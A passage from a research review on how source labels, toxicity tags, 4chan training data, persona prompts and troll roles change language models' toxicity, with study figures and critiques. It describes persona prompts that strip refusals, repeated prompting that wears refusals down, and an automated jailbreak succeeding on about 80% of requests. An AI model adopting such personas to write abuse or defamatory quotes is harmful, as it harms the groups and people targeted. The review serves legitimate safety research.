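Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, compared kinds of labels on real text. They trained models of 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. The labels were full web addresses for some models, scores for educational quality for others, and a topic and a format, such as "Health" and "Knowledge Article", for others. A random tenth of the training text had no label.

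Only web addresses made training more efficient. When the test prompts included five worked examples, the model trained with address labels needed 60 billion tokens to match an ordinary model trained on 100 billion. Without worked examples, it had almost no advantage (46.9% against 46.7%), which agrees with Higuchi and colleagues' finding about short prompts. When Fan and colleagues tried to reproduce MeCo's improvement, their version scored no higher than ordinary training, possibly because they used different data and a different test suite.

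Topic and format labels were useful for steering. Fan and colleagues amplified the influence of a label by comparing the model's scores for each possible next token with and without it:

score = score without label + γ × (score with label − score without label)

At γ = 0 the label has no effect, at γ = 1 the model uses it normally, and higher values exaggerate its effect. With γ at 1.5, topic and format labels raised GPT-4o's average rating of the model's continuations on health topics from 8.0 to 9.1 out of 10. The rating for the model with address labels rose from 8.2 to 8.7. Higher values could also produce false statements. The model completed a sentence about why Julius Caesar was assassinated with "he wore too much jewelry" when γ was 4 and the label was for a fashion blog.

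Fan and colleagues also show one continuation of "Paris is known for" under a New York Times web address and one under a Reddit address. The newspaper address produced a numbered list of plain facts. The Reddit address produced a chattier passage, written directly to the reader, with no insults. This looks like a change of register without a loss of civility, but it is a single example from a model trained on educational pages.

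Separate topic and format labels could be useful for studying register because a researcher could keep the topic fixed and change only the format, such as from an article to a forum discussion. Changing a web address changes topic, format and community all at once.

### Tagging sentences as good or bad

A label can also mark a text's quality instead of its source. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) trained small models (124 million parameters) on 3.3 billion tokens of varied text. They scored every sentence with Detoxify and put a "good" tag before sentences below a toxicity threshold and a "bad" tag before the rest. The models learned from both kinds of sentence but were always given the "good" tag when generating text.

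Across 4,096 unprompted samples, the average toxicity score was 0.0141 for an ordinary model and 0.0011 for the model trained with tags, about 13 times lower. Korbak and colleagues also tried removing toxic documents and several ways of penalising or down-weighting toxic text, but tagging gave the best balance between low toxicity and general ability. It kept its advantage when they used an automated search for prompts that elicit offensive text. Because Detoxify both assigned the tags and scored the results, the model may partly have learned to avoid anything Detoxify rates as toxic, including harmless swearing.

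The reduction was much larger than the one Gehman and colleagues achieved by placing a non-toxic tag before GPT-2's prompts. Korbak and colleagues tagged individual sentences, which worked substantially better than tagging whole documents. They also used tags from the start of training. When they instead trained an ordinary model and added tags only for a later stage of 1.6 billion or 330 million tokens, it remained considerably more toxic than the model trained with tags throughout. Separating offensive text from other text throughout training seems to be more effective than letting a model learn to imitate offensive text and then teaching it not to.

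A tagged model can change its own tag halfway through a text, because it was trained on many documents in which offensive sentences follow polite ones. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) explains that the researchers prevented this by setting the probability of both tags to zero during the toxicity tests, so the model with the low toxicity score could not relabel its own text as bad. This would be a sensible safeguard in a deployed system, but the score is less convincing as evidence of the model's disposition, since the model was civil under a tag that marked civil text.

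How much tags reduce toxicity depends on the test. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested two tagging methods that Prabhumoye and colleagues proposed in 2023. One labels training text with its toxicity score, and the other with a sentence stating whether it is toxic. Li and colleagues used Perspective to score the resulting models' output from 0 to 100 on prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and from ToxiGen, a collection of benign and hateful statements about 13 demographic groups.

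On ToxiGen, average toxicity was 22.0 with the numerical label and 19.0 with the sentence, compared with 41.4 for an untagged model trained on filtered text. On RealToxicityPrompts, the scores were 28.3 and 30.1, compared with 31.2 for the untagged model. Tags for non-toxic text therefore had little effect on toxicity when the model was continuing half-sentences.

### Adding 4chan text to the training data

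Meta's *OPT* (2022) describes a model with 175 billion parameters that was more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts than comparable models from OpenAI and Google. Its developers suspected that unmoderated social media posts in the training data were the cause, but they did not test this by training a version without those posts.

Li and colleagues ran a controlled version of that experiment. They trained one-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of filtered web text, about 20 billion tokens, plus varying amounts of text from the 4chan /pol/ collection that Papasavva and colleagues assembled. The 4chan share rose from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points. They trained each version twice and did not label the sources.

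They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. One was to begin the prompt with an instruction to be respectful and unbiased. Another was steering, which shifts the model's internal activity away from a direction associated with toxicity while it writes. They also applied supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from examples of good answers, and direct preference optimisation (DPO). Both are standard forms of post-training, and neither was aimed specifically at toxicity. The table gives average toxicity for models trained with no 4chan text and with 10%.

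| Treatment | ToxiGen, 0% → 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, 0% → 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 → 49.5 | 31.2 → 46.1 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 → 29.1 | 31.0 → 24.8 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 → 16.3 | 24.8 → 20.1 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 → 8.2 | 20.4 → 14.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 → 2.6 | 13.3 → 7.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 → 37.6 | 28.0 → 25.8 |
| DPO | 38.9 → 27.5 | 29.7 → 13.0 |

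Without treatment, the 4chan text made the model more toxic, as expected. With every treatment, the model trained on 4chan text was less toxic than the one trained without it. Under steering, the benefit peaked when about 10% of the training data was 4chan text and shrank beyond that. Li and colleagues propose that a model needs enough examples of toxicity to represent it clearly and separately from other concepts, and that a clearer representation is easier to suppress.

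On RealToxicityPrompts, an instruction to be respectful had almost no effect on the model trained only on filtered text, but it nearly halved the toxicity of the model trained on 10% 4chan text. Training on 4chan therefore made the model more toxic by default but also more responsive to the instruction. Because it was trained on both kinds of text, the model may have learned to distinguish them and to produce either.

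The advantage under steering is less consistent than it appears in the table once the damage steering does to a model's general ability to predict text is taken into account. Strong steering of the model without 4chan text and medium steering of the model with it led to similar losses on ordinary web pages (2.88 and 2.85, where lower is better). At these settings, the model with 4chan text was much less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3).

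It is also unclear whether the toxicity of the added text produced the benefit. Li and colleagues describe 4chan as almost completely toxic, but Papasavva and colleagues found that only 37% of the posts with text scored above 0.5 for toxicity. The added posts also contained conversation, slang and political arguments, and they made the training set larger. Adding an equal amount of text from a polite forum instead would have helped separate these explanations. If those models had been just as easy to detoxify, exposure to abuse would not explain the benefit.

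### What carries over to chat models

Gao and colleagues say they did not study how labels interact with post-training. Their experiments can therefore show that a base model learns to associate a manner of writing with a venue, but not whether that association still has any effect after a developer trains the model to answer as an assistant.

Li and colleagues found that, after DPO, the model with 10% 4chan text in its pretraining data scored less than half as high on RealToxicityPrompts as the model without any. This suggests that developers can get a civil chat model without removing all anonymous, abusive text from pretraining. But the improvement depended heavily on the method, since supervised fine-tuning produced only a small difference. The models were also tiny by 2026 standards, and the tests did not include long hostile threads, which might have brought back the abusive manner.

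A separate test suggests that a determined user could get past the steering. Li and colleagues used an automated attack that searches for wording to make a model comply with harmful requests. It succeeded on about 80% of 200 requests against the unsteered models, whether or not they were trained on 4chan text. Strong steering lowered the rate to 46% for the model trained without 4chan text and 38.5% for the model trained with it, a difference of 15 requests that could be due to chance. They did not report results for the attack on the models trained with DPO.

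A web address also plays a different role in a chat. During MeCo's training, it came before the document and identified the source of the whole text. In a user's message, it may only name a site the user wants to discuss, and the reply still has to come from the assistant. A chat model should therefore be much less likely to write like a 4chan poster when a user mentions the site's address than when a user asks it to write as one.

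## Persona experiments on chat models

A persona prompt tells a chat model directly whom to imitate, whereas a web address only suggests who might be writing. The persona usually goes in the system prompt, which contains instructions for the whole conversation. Researchers have used persona prompts to test how much of a model's courtesy remains when it plays a different character. In some models, a one-sentence prompt removes most of it. But the personas differ from the default assistant in much more than whether anyone could trace them, and some explicitly name the trait they bring out.

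### ChatGPT as a good, a normal and a bad person

*Toxicity in CHATGPT* (Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known experiment, which is now mostly of historical interest. It tested gpt-3.5-turbo, the model that OpenAI offered to developers as ChatGPT in March 2023, with 90 personas: 69 public figures such as politicians, dictators and journalists, 12 ordinary names from six countries, and 9 bare descriptions such as "a good person".

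The model had two tasks under each persona. In the first, it made a statement about one of 123 topics, such as a country, a religion or a profession. Most of the analysis uses prompts that asked for something bad about the topic. The researchers collected five answers for every pairing of persona and topic and kept the highest Perspective score. In the second task, the model continued 2,000 half-sentences from RealToxicityPrompts, once each. The two tasks produced just over half a million outputs. The researchers also measured how often the model answered, rather than refused, requests designed to elicit toxic text.

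| Persona | Toxicity of statements (highest of five) | Share of provocative requests answered | Toxicity of continuations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| A good person | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| A normal person | 0.14 | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| A bad person | 0.62 | 0.96 | 0.42 |
| A nasty person | 0.63 | 0.92 | 0.53 |
| A terrible person | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.49 |

Keeping only the highest of five scores makes occasional abuse look common, as it did with the 25 continuations in RealToxicityPrompts. Refusals may have widened the gap between personas further. In five attempts, a model that answers 13% of requests gives fewer than one answer on average, while one that answers 96% gives almost five. If the researchers scored only answers, as their description implies, the bad person persona had many more chances to produce a high score.

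The continuations are better evidence, because the model wrote only one per prompt and nobody asked it for anything negative. Their average toxicity still rose from 0.09 to 0.42. However, Deshpande and colleagues spread their 2,000 half-sentences evenly over the toxicity scale, so about half were toxic, compared with 22% in the full benchmark. Because the prompts were so provocative, the increase is weak evidence about everyday use.

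The wording of the request also affected the statements' scores. The average was 0.28 for requests for something bad about a topic, 0.17 for neutral requests, and 0.13 for requests for something good. Even with neutral requests, more than 8% of statements scored above 0.5.

### Journalists and businesspeople

A nasty persona is not necessarily anonymous. When a model told to speak as a nasty person writes abuse, it is following the instruction, so the result gives no reason to think that accountability had kept it civil before. The prompts for public figures are more informative because they contain only a name.

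Dictator personas had the highest average toxicity for statements, at 0.40, followed by journalists at 0.29, sportspeople at 0.24, politicians from democracies at 0.18 and businesspeople at 0.15. Journalists scored almost twice as high as businesspeople, although a simple explanation based on accountability predicts that they would be among the most courteous, because they sign their work and can lose their jobs over it.

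The accountability account could be defended by appealing to the rewards of each occupation, but this gives up the idea that a known name makes writing civil. A dictator is easy to identify but hard to punish, and a columnist may win readers by attacking people. Rost and colleagues explained the harsh signed comments on German petitions in a similar way. The sample is also small, with 12 journalists and 6 businesspeople. One of the journalists was Andrew Breitbart, a combative political publisher, so the group may not represent ordinary reporters. On the half-sentences, journalists scored 0.15, businesspeople 0.11, and dictators only 0.16. Most of the difference between occupations therefore appeared when the model had to give an opinion, usually a negative one.

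A persona's reputation predicted its toxicity fairly well. Deshpande and colleagues asked an older OpenAI model how likely each persona was to be "bad", and the answers correlated with toxicity at 0.7. Personas that were bare descriptions may have strengthened this correlation, since "a bad person" is bad by definition. But reputation also fits the differences between politicians. The model's toxicity score was 0.35 as Richard Nixon and 0.13 as Nelson Mandela, though both are equally identifiable. A text predictor that had learned from what people write about the two men could produce this difference without representing accountability.

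None of the 90 personas isolates anonymity. A pair of prompts that differed only in whether a columnist signed their work would have done so.

### The same personas in Chinese models

In *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) translated most of these personas into Chinese and tested them on Qwen-Turbo, Ernie 4.5 Turbo, DeepSeek-V3 and Hunyuan-Standard. They asked for statements about 240 social groups, worded the request six ways, and collected three answers per combination, for a total of nearly 1.5 million texts. Like Deshpande and colleagues, they reported the highest toxicity score among answers that were not refusals.

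Negative personas raised toxicity in all four models, while "a good person" had almost no effect. The bare descriptions as a group, which included the good and normal person, raised the toxicity score by about 0.145 in Qwen and 0.075 in Hunyuan. The largest increase was nearly 0.40, for DeepSeek speaking as dictators from the first millennium. Although the models were trained in the same few years and in the same language, they evidently differed greatly in how well they resisted the same prompt.

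Liu and colleagues also report ratios, the largest of which should be interpreted with care. Under one persona, Ernie's toxicity rose more than fortyfold from a default close to zero. A rise from 0.005 to 0.2, for example, would also be fortyfold, but 0.2 is well below the usual threshold for calling a text toxic.

Qwen and Ernie refused less often under the bare descriptions, so the persona may have worked on them by exposing answers that refusals would otherwise have blocked. DeepSeek refused more often under the same descriptions, but the answers it did give became much more toxic, so the persona must also have changed how the model answered.

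The models' refusals also depended on the target. They refused most often when the request concerned sexual orientation, disease, disability, race, ethnicity or religion, and seldom when it concerned age or education. When they did answer, their responses about physical appearance and sexual orientation tended to be the most toxic. This pattern looks more like the result of training against insults to particular groups than of a disposition to be civil to people in general. Liu and colleagues warn that Perspective may miss what counts as toxic in Chinese, which could distort comparisons between targets.

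Liu and colleagues also sent some prompts ten times, and refusal rates fell with repetition, from about 30% to below 20% in Qwen and from about 50% to just over 30% in Hunyuan. They interpret this as a weakening of the safeguards. But the models had no memory of earlier requests, so repetition can't have weakened the safeguards. The same decline would appear if a prompt counted as refused only when every attempt so far had been refused, which is the rule they used for their main analysis. If they used it here too, the result shows that refusal is partly random and that a persistent user will often get an answer eventually.

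### Models told to act as trolls

Two studies come closer to the anonymous register by asking chat models to play internet trolls. In *Designing Synthetic Discussion Generation Systems*, Tsirmpas, Androutsopoulos and Pavlopoulos (2025) simulated online discussions using six open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with copies of a single model in each discussion. Each discussion began with comments from a real discussion that had turned hostile. Every participant had a 30% chance of being told to act as a troll, and the others did not know who the trolls were.

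A simple instruction was enough to make the trolls toxic. More surprisingly, the other participants, who were told only to behave like people in a discussion, ignored the trolls, and their own toxicity did not rise with the number of trolls. The human participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, trolled more when a thread opened with abuse. The non-troll models became hostile only after the researchers told them to react to toxic comments. This instruction raised toxicity even in discussions without trolls, so it did more than make the models notice toxic comments that were already there.

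This is some evidence that a chat model can stay civil in an uncivil setting, since a pure text predictor should have adopted the thread's tone. However, the test was mild in one respect, because each participant saw only the last three comments, and Arora and colleagues' work suggests that suppressed behaviour may return only after many examples.

Real hostility doesn't reliably provoke chat models either. *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026) describes chatbots that talked with people who had posted toxic comments. In 21% of the conversations, the person trolled or was hostile to the chatbot, but the chatbots typically stayed calm and kept encouraging the person to reflect.

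Lee, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Benchmarks*, gave trolling roles to GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and a DeepSeek version of Llama to produce test material for moderation systems. Each role combined one of six trolling strategies with an invented Reddit profile, which included a username, an account age and some interests. Each model wrote 3,000 comments for real Reddit threads. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o itself then judged the comments and on average rated 96.8% of them harmful.

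Without the roles, the figure was still 90.4%. Those prompts presumably asked for harmful comments too, since ordinary replies could hardly reach that rate and Lee and colleagues describe GPT-4o without a role as prone to refusals. The role made the most difference to GPT-4o, whose rate rose from 83% to 97%, while Llama 3.1 was already above 99% without one. For a check by human readers, the researchers also told agents with personas to write helpful comments. The majority vote of five readers correctly separated harmful from harmless comments 96% of the time. The instruction to troll therefore seems to have mattered much more than writing under an invented username.

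The trolls often wrote politely phrased comments. In one thread about K-pop singers' usernames, a troll replied in complete, grammatical sentences with a gibe about cosmetic surgery. Perspective flagged only 20% of the trolling comments, even though Lee and colleagues lowered the threshold from the usual 0.5 to 0.2. It flagged 44% and 49% of the comments in two existing collections of trolling. A study that relied on toxicity scores would have counted most of the model's trolling comments as civil. Lee and colleagues suggest that safety training may have held back openly aggressive language. If so, the training preserved some of the accountable register even while the model was trolling, which that register normally discourages.

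### Villains who shout instead of scheming

Another group of researchers found that chat models are poor at playing bad people. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, tested 18 models on 800 fictional characters, mostly from novels. They divided the characters equally into moral paragons, flawed but good people, egoists and villains. The prompt described the model as an expert actor and supplied a character profile and a scene. A language model then looked for lapses from the character and gave each one a severity of 1 to 5, from which the researchers calculated a score:

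score = 5 − 0.5 × total severity − 0.1 × worst lapse + 0.15 × number of turns

The last term compensates for the greater chance of mistakes in a longer dialogue. Average scores were 3.21 for paragons, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. Most of the decline came between the flawed but good characters and the egoists, where characters change from well-meaning to self-serving.

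This seems to contradict the persona studies because the two kinds of study measure different things. Yi and colleagues measured whether a portrayal was faithful, and a model can portray a villain unfaithfully by making the character too rude. In one scene, a cunning queen tries to talk her way into a suspicious king's tower. Claude Opus 4.1 had the two trade insults and threats, although they were supposed to be manipulating each other. GLM-4.6, which portrayed villains better than the other models, wrote a tense exchange of veiled provocations. A toxicity classifier would probably score Claude's less faithful version as more toxic.

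Yi and colleagues blame safety training, which they think suppresses deceit more strongly than plain aggression. Hypocritical, deceitful and selfish villains did receive some of the heaviest penalties, and Claude models ranked much lower on villains than on general conversation. But safety training does not easily explain why, among villains, the trait "loyal" drew a higher average penalty (3.74) than "manipulative" (3.39) or "cruel" (3.33), since no developer trains a model to avoid loyalty. Scheming characters may just be harder to write, because the author has to keep track of what each person knows and is hiding. Comparing base models with their chat versions would help separate lack of skill from the effects of training, but the study tested only chat models. Its scores also depend on another language model's judgement.

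If the explanation is right, a model might be willing to write insults for a character but unable to sustain a convincing deception. It would then look worse on a toxicity test than on a test of how it treats people. The trolls in Lee and colleagues' study suggest the opposite pattern for short comments, which need far less planning than a deception sustained through a whole scene.

### What developers report about 2026 models

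The models in these experiments are all older than the leading models of late 2026. The main public evidence on the newer models is in system cards, the documents in which developers describe how they tested a model, and the results reported there are broadly encouraging. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.8 generally did as well as or better than its predecessor on harmful requests, and that Claude Opus 5 kept high rates of harmless answers to single harmful requests. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests from real use and from human testers who try to provoke failures. It says the improvement extends to severe cases where the danger comes from the wider context rather than an explicit request.

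These claims concern harmful requests in general. They don't cover how often either company's model writes hateful or harassing text after an operator casts it as a hostile character, so we can't tell from them whether the jump that Deshpande and colleagues measured in 2023 has disappeared.

According to Anthropic, Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where the system prompt includes safety instructions, than when developers used it with no system prompt. Deshpande and colleagues also assigned their personas through the system prompt, so this channel still shifts behaviour in a 2026 model, at least towards caution. Anthropic's result doesn't show whether a hostile persona could shift it as far in the other direction.

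OpenAI cautions in a September update to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. The caution refers to OpenAI's alignment tests, but it applies equally to hateful role play.

### When the insults reach someone

The usual reply to persona studies is that a model speaking as a character is depicting that character. On this view, the 0.62 figure for "a bad person" measures how well the model follows instructions.

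*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) offers some support for distinguishing a model from the roles it plays. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3 answered a questionnaire about moral values while playing eight toxic characters, and in these roles they consistently gave low importance to care and fairness. Versions of the same models that further training had made misaligned still rated both highly, and none of the eight roles reproduced their answers. The distinction may be less clear inside a model. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers found that GPT-4o has an internal feature for a "toxic persona" that responds strongly to prompts designed to replace the assistant's character.

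The reply that such output is only depiction is convincing for the villains in Yi and colleagues' study, because their victims exist only in the story. It is weaker for the statements Deshpande and colleagues collected, which were about real nations, religions and professions. Many were in the voice of a real person who had never said them. Speaking as Steve Jobs, for instance, the model delivered a tirade against the European Union. Deshpande and colleagues argue that such text could defame the person imitated and hurt a user who did not expect it. A reader who saw it without the prompt could also mistake it for a real quotation.

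Lee and colleagues' trolls are a harder case. The researchers used archived threads and posted nothing, so their models insulted no one. But an operator who planned to publish the replies on a live forum could give the model the same input. If the model writes the comment either way, whether it is depiction or harassment depends entirely on the operator, and the model's civility doesn't protect anyone from being harassed.

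Chat models seem to refuse when a prompt makes the victim obvious. In *TriEval*, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Claude Haiku all declined to write a message telling someone they were worthless, and several mentioned the distress it would cause. That test made the request directly, without a persona, while Lee and colleagues supplied a role and a thread to reply to, and mostly used larger and different models, so the contrast is only suggestive. A direct test would give one model the same trolling role and thread twice, with one prompt saying that the thread is fictional and the other that the reply will appear under a real person's post. A model that distinguishes depicting trolling from doing it should play the troll in the first case and refuse, or at least soften the comment, in the second.

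## Chat models asked to write as social media users

Researchers who study online behaviour increasingly use chat models as stand-ins for people. They give the model an ordinary user's profile and a real post, then ask it to reply as that user. Unlike a troll prompt, this request doesn't call for hostility. Researchers can compare the model's replies with the users' real ones, and a model that copies people faithfully should be rude about as often as they are.

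### Replies on X with and without a user's past posts

In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025) asked six models to write as 1,186 X users who had discussed the 2024 US presidential election. The models were Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3, and a small and a large model each from Mistral and DeepSeek. They replied to posts the users had answered, in no more than 100 characters.

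One prompt described the user only by political leaning, as a number from −1 (left) to 1 (right). The other instead gave the user's names on the site, their bio and 30 of their posts. The researchers counted a reply as toxic if Perspective scored it above 0.6.

About 5% of the users' own replies were toxic, or roughly 195 out of 3,900. All six models produced few toxic replies when given only the user's political leaning. They produced more when given the user's bio and posts, and the Google models exceeded the human rate. It is hard to say by how much, because the study charts each model's rate without printing the numbers. The low rate with only the political leaning was not a large error, since a model that never wrote anything toxic would still have matched about 95% of the human replies on toxicity.

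The models might simply have reproduced the rudeness in the posts they were shown. To check, Nudo and colleagues ranked each reply against the 30 posts in its prompt:

percentile = 100 × (number of sample posts no more toxic than the reply) / 30

Suppose a user has only five sample posts, with toxicity scores of 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.20 and 0.60. A reply that scores 0.25 is at least as toxic as four of the five, which puts it at the 80th percentile. For a very polite user whose highest score is 0.05, a reply that scores 0.10 reaches the 100th percentile, although hardly anyone would call it toxic. The percentile therefore measures a reply's toxicity only relative to the posts of the user the model is imitating.

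If a model wrote exactly as its user does, its replies would be equally likely to fall at any toxicity rank among the 30 sample posts in the prompt. They would average about the 50th percentile, and about 1 in 31 would be more toxic than all the sample posts. In most cases, the models' replies centred above the 50th percentile, and the larger models overshot it by more. The Google models' replies were spread fairly evenly except for a sharp peak at the 100th percentile, so an unusually large share were at least as toxic as the most toxic sample post.

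This is good evidence that the models did more than copy the average tone of the posts, but weaker evidence that they were ruder than people would have been in the same situation. People may be ruder than usual when they answer a provocative political post, and the study gave percentile ranks only to the models' replies. If the users' real replies also centred above the 50th percentile, part of the overshoot would be ordinary human behaviour.

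### What else the past posts changed

The sample posts also changed the format of the replies. The table covers replies that a classifier judged to be pro-Democratic and gives the share with three common features of posts on X, first when the larger models were given only the user's leaning and then when they were given the bio and posts.

| Writer | Mentions another account | Contains an emoji | Contains a hashtag |
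|---|---|---|---|
| Human users | 98% | 13% | 4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5% → 74% | 15% → 32% | 35% → 13% |
| Mistral 123B | 17% → 66% | 26% → 51% | 34% → 51% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 2% → 54% | 39% → 66% | 83% → 71% |

When given the posts, all three models mentioned other accounts much more often, as real users do. Gemini and DeepSeek also moved closer to the human rate for hashtags, but all three models moved further from it for emojis. Nudo and colleagues call the general pattern "generative exaggeration", in which a model picks out a person's most noticeable traits and overdoes them. The term fits the emojis well but not Gemini and DeepSeek's hashtags, which they overused most when given only a political label.

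The replies also became more partisan. When DeepSeek imitated Republican-leaning users, the share of its replies that supported the Republican side rose from about 45% to 95%. When it imitated politically neutral users, the share of neutral replies fell from 71% to 13%. People who take sides in an election argument probably insult others more often than people who don't, so the past posts may have made the models ruder mainly by making them more partisan. Comparing toxicity only among replies with the same political slant would help separate the two effects.

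### Which prompts make a model sound human

In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) measured how well a computer can tell a model's replies from real ones. They tested nine open models on posts from X, Bluesky and Reddit's r/politics. For each setup, they trained a classifier on equal numbers of human and generated replies, so guessing would give an accuracy of 50%.

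When the prompt described the user's interests and style, the classifier was always at least 85% accurate. The researchers then added more information step by step.

| Added to the prompt or model | Effect on the classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Description of the user | Almost none, or a slight increase |
| Ten of the user's past replies | Down by about 2–6% |
| Related posts by the same user | Down by a further 2–10% |
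| Further training on users' replies | Mixed, with some models becoming easier to detect |

GPT-4o wrote each description after reading the user's replies, so the description contained information about how that person wrote, but it was much less useful than ten actual replies. A description such as "sarcastic and blunt" may not give a model enough information to write sarcasm the way that person does.

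Base models were harder to detect than chat models. This agrees with Kang and colleagues' finding that chat models predict human messages poorly, and suggests that post-training gives models a recognisable style that a persona description doesn't remove. Size made little difference, since the 70-billion-parameter Llama base model was no harder to detect than the 8-billion version.

Replies written in a more human style were no closer in meaning to what the users had said. Pagan and colleagues measured how similar each generated reply was in meaning to the real one, on a scale where 1 means the same. With the prompts that best fooled the classifier, median similarity fell from 0.18 to 0.16 on X and from 0.25 to 0.20 on Reddit. The past posts evidently helped the models imitate style but not predict a person's opinion.

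### Whether the models were too polite or too rude

The toxicity score was among the features that best separated generated replies from human ones on all three platforms. Pagan and colleagues don't report the direction or size of the difference, so this result alone doesn't show that the models were too polite. The score would have been just as useful to a classifier if the models had been much ruder than people.

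The models were probably more polite than people. *The Collective Turing Test* (Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier version of the same work as showing that language models, especially those built as assistants, use considerably less toxic language than people. This description is probably accurate, since Pagan is an author of both papers, but it gives no figure.

After Pagan and colleagues improved the prompts, toxicity became more important to the classifier on X and Reddit. The models may have learned to copy hashtags and sentence length but stayed too polite, leaving toxicity as one of the few remaining clues. But the improved prompts included past posts, which Nudo and colleagues found could push some models' toxicity above the human rate. Some models may therefore have gone from too polite to too rude, which would also make them easy to recognise by their toxicity.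 Publishing the average toxicity of the human and generated replies at each step would show which explanation is right.

### Whether readers notice

Bouleimen and colleagues tested human readers instead of a classifier. They took Reddit posts on subjects such as quick meals, ice hockey and whether it is acceptable to take off your shoes in a cinema. They then had GPT-4o or Llama 3 70B replace every comment under each post, keeping the number of comments, their approximate lengths and who replied to whom. The final sample of 203 people compared real and generated threads side by side and tried to pick the human one.

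Readers trying to pick the human thread out of two chose wrongly 39% of the time. A perfect imitation would produce 50%, which is a stricter standard than the 30% traditionally associated with passing the Turing test, the figure Bouleimen and colleagues note was exceeded. Llama 3 came close to 50%, as readers identified the human thread only 56% of the time, compared with 66% for GPT-4o.

The researchers call their prompt minimal because it assigned no individual personas and gave no sample comments. But besides naming a role, they told the model to express its opinions rather than help anyone, and not to reassure other users or openly agree with them. They also asked for some typos and suggested leaving off the final full stop. The result therefore shows how much a list of Reddit habits can change a model's writing, but gives little evidence about the effect of the word "Reddit" itself.

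The generated threads kept some of the assistant's manner despite these instructions. The researchers asked participants how they had recognised the generated threads and analysed the answers of the 58 who had done best. About 19% of them mentioned conformity, which includes agreeing too much with other users, even though the prompt had discouraged open agreement. Another 14% mentioned excessive politeness, and 12% mentioned a lack of swearing or other emotional language. The most common answer, from 49%, was formality according to the paper's table but a lack of humour or sarcasm according to its text.

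Bouleimen and colleagues did not measure toxicity and deliberately avoided sensitive subjects. A courteous model can pass for human in a conversation about feta cheese because most people are courteous there too, but it might be much easier to spot in a hostile political thread.

### Simulated forums

In a simulated forum, models reply to each other as well as to people, so rudeness can spread. The ordinary participants in Tsirmpas and colleagues' simulations ignored the trolls unless the researchers told them to respond to toxic comments. Even with trolls present and that instruction given, only the 8-billion-parameter Llama model clearly became more toxic as discussions went on, while the larger Qwen model seemed unable to produce toxic speech.

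Tsirmpas and colleagues gave some participants personal details such as age and occupation. They then measured how much the comments within each discussion repeated each other's wording, and compared the results with human discussions. The details brought all six models closer to the human pattern, so a personal background can change what a model talks about. The instruction to react to toxic comments moved four of the six models further from the human pattern.

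Fidone, Passaro and Guidotti (2026), in *Evaluating Online Moderation Via LLM-Powered Counterfactual Simulations*, avoided refusals by using an "uncensored" version of the open model SOLAR. They invented 30 users with realistic combinations of personality traits and demographic details, and had the model post and comment as them. Before running the simulations, they compared the output of three prompts with real Reddit comments using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different.

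| What the prompt said about toxic language | Divergence from the toxicity of real comments |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.37 |
| The model may use it | 0.57 |
| The model should adjust it to the information supplied | 0.07 |

This is a large effect for a change in the instructions. It also shows that removing refusals isn't enough to make a model write like Reddit users. The divergence doesn't show whether the first prompt produced too little or too much toxicity, but too little seems more likely because explicit permission improved the match.

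With the third prompt, the toxicity of a comment correlated with that of the post it answered (0.39). When Fidone and colleagues put the five most toxic users in a group with the least toxic one, toxicity rose above its level in the full population. They interpret these results as evidence that toxicity is contagious among the simulated users. But they had instructed the model to adjust its language to the information supplied, which included the post, so the instruction itself produced some of the contagion. Posts and replies also shared a topic, and a topic such as abortion is likely to provoke more hostility in both than one such as gardening.

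The simulation also came closer to accountability by having a moderator message any user who posted a toxic comment. The message went into that user's memory and became part of later prompts. A standard message changed total toxicity by −6% to +5% across five runs. Messages tailored to each user, with the moderator free to choose the tone, reduced it by 8–11% in four runs and had no effect in the fifth. These effects are small for a direct reprimand, and three of the four reductions met only a loose standard of statistical significance (p < 0.1). The effects may have been small because the messages carried no penalty for the user.

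### What the platform's name contributes

In Pagan and colleagues' experiment, the models imitated X users best and Reddit users worst. That result can't show how a model responds to a platform's name, because the X, Bluesky and Reddit groups contained different people discussing different things. The Reddit users all came from a political community, and each Bluesky "user" was a cluster of similar accounts.

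A cleaner comparison would be to ask a model to comment on the same news story as a user of LinkedIn, Reddit or 4chan, changing only the site named in the prompt. LinkedIn users normally post under their own names in front of colleagues and employers, so this would contrast an accountable setting with an anonymous one. But the sites also differ in their customs, not only in anonymity.

Comparing a model's posts for 4chan's /pol/ with its posts for an equally anonymous 4chan hobby board would help separate the effect of anonymity from that of a board's customs. Comparing its posts for LinkedIn with those for an anonymous forum in the same profession would also help. If the posts were rude only on /pol/, they would be following that board's customs. If they were also ruder on the professional forum than on LinkedIn, anonymity would be a more plausible explanation.

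### Why past posts change a model more than a role does

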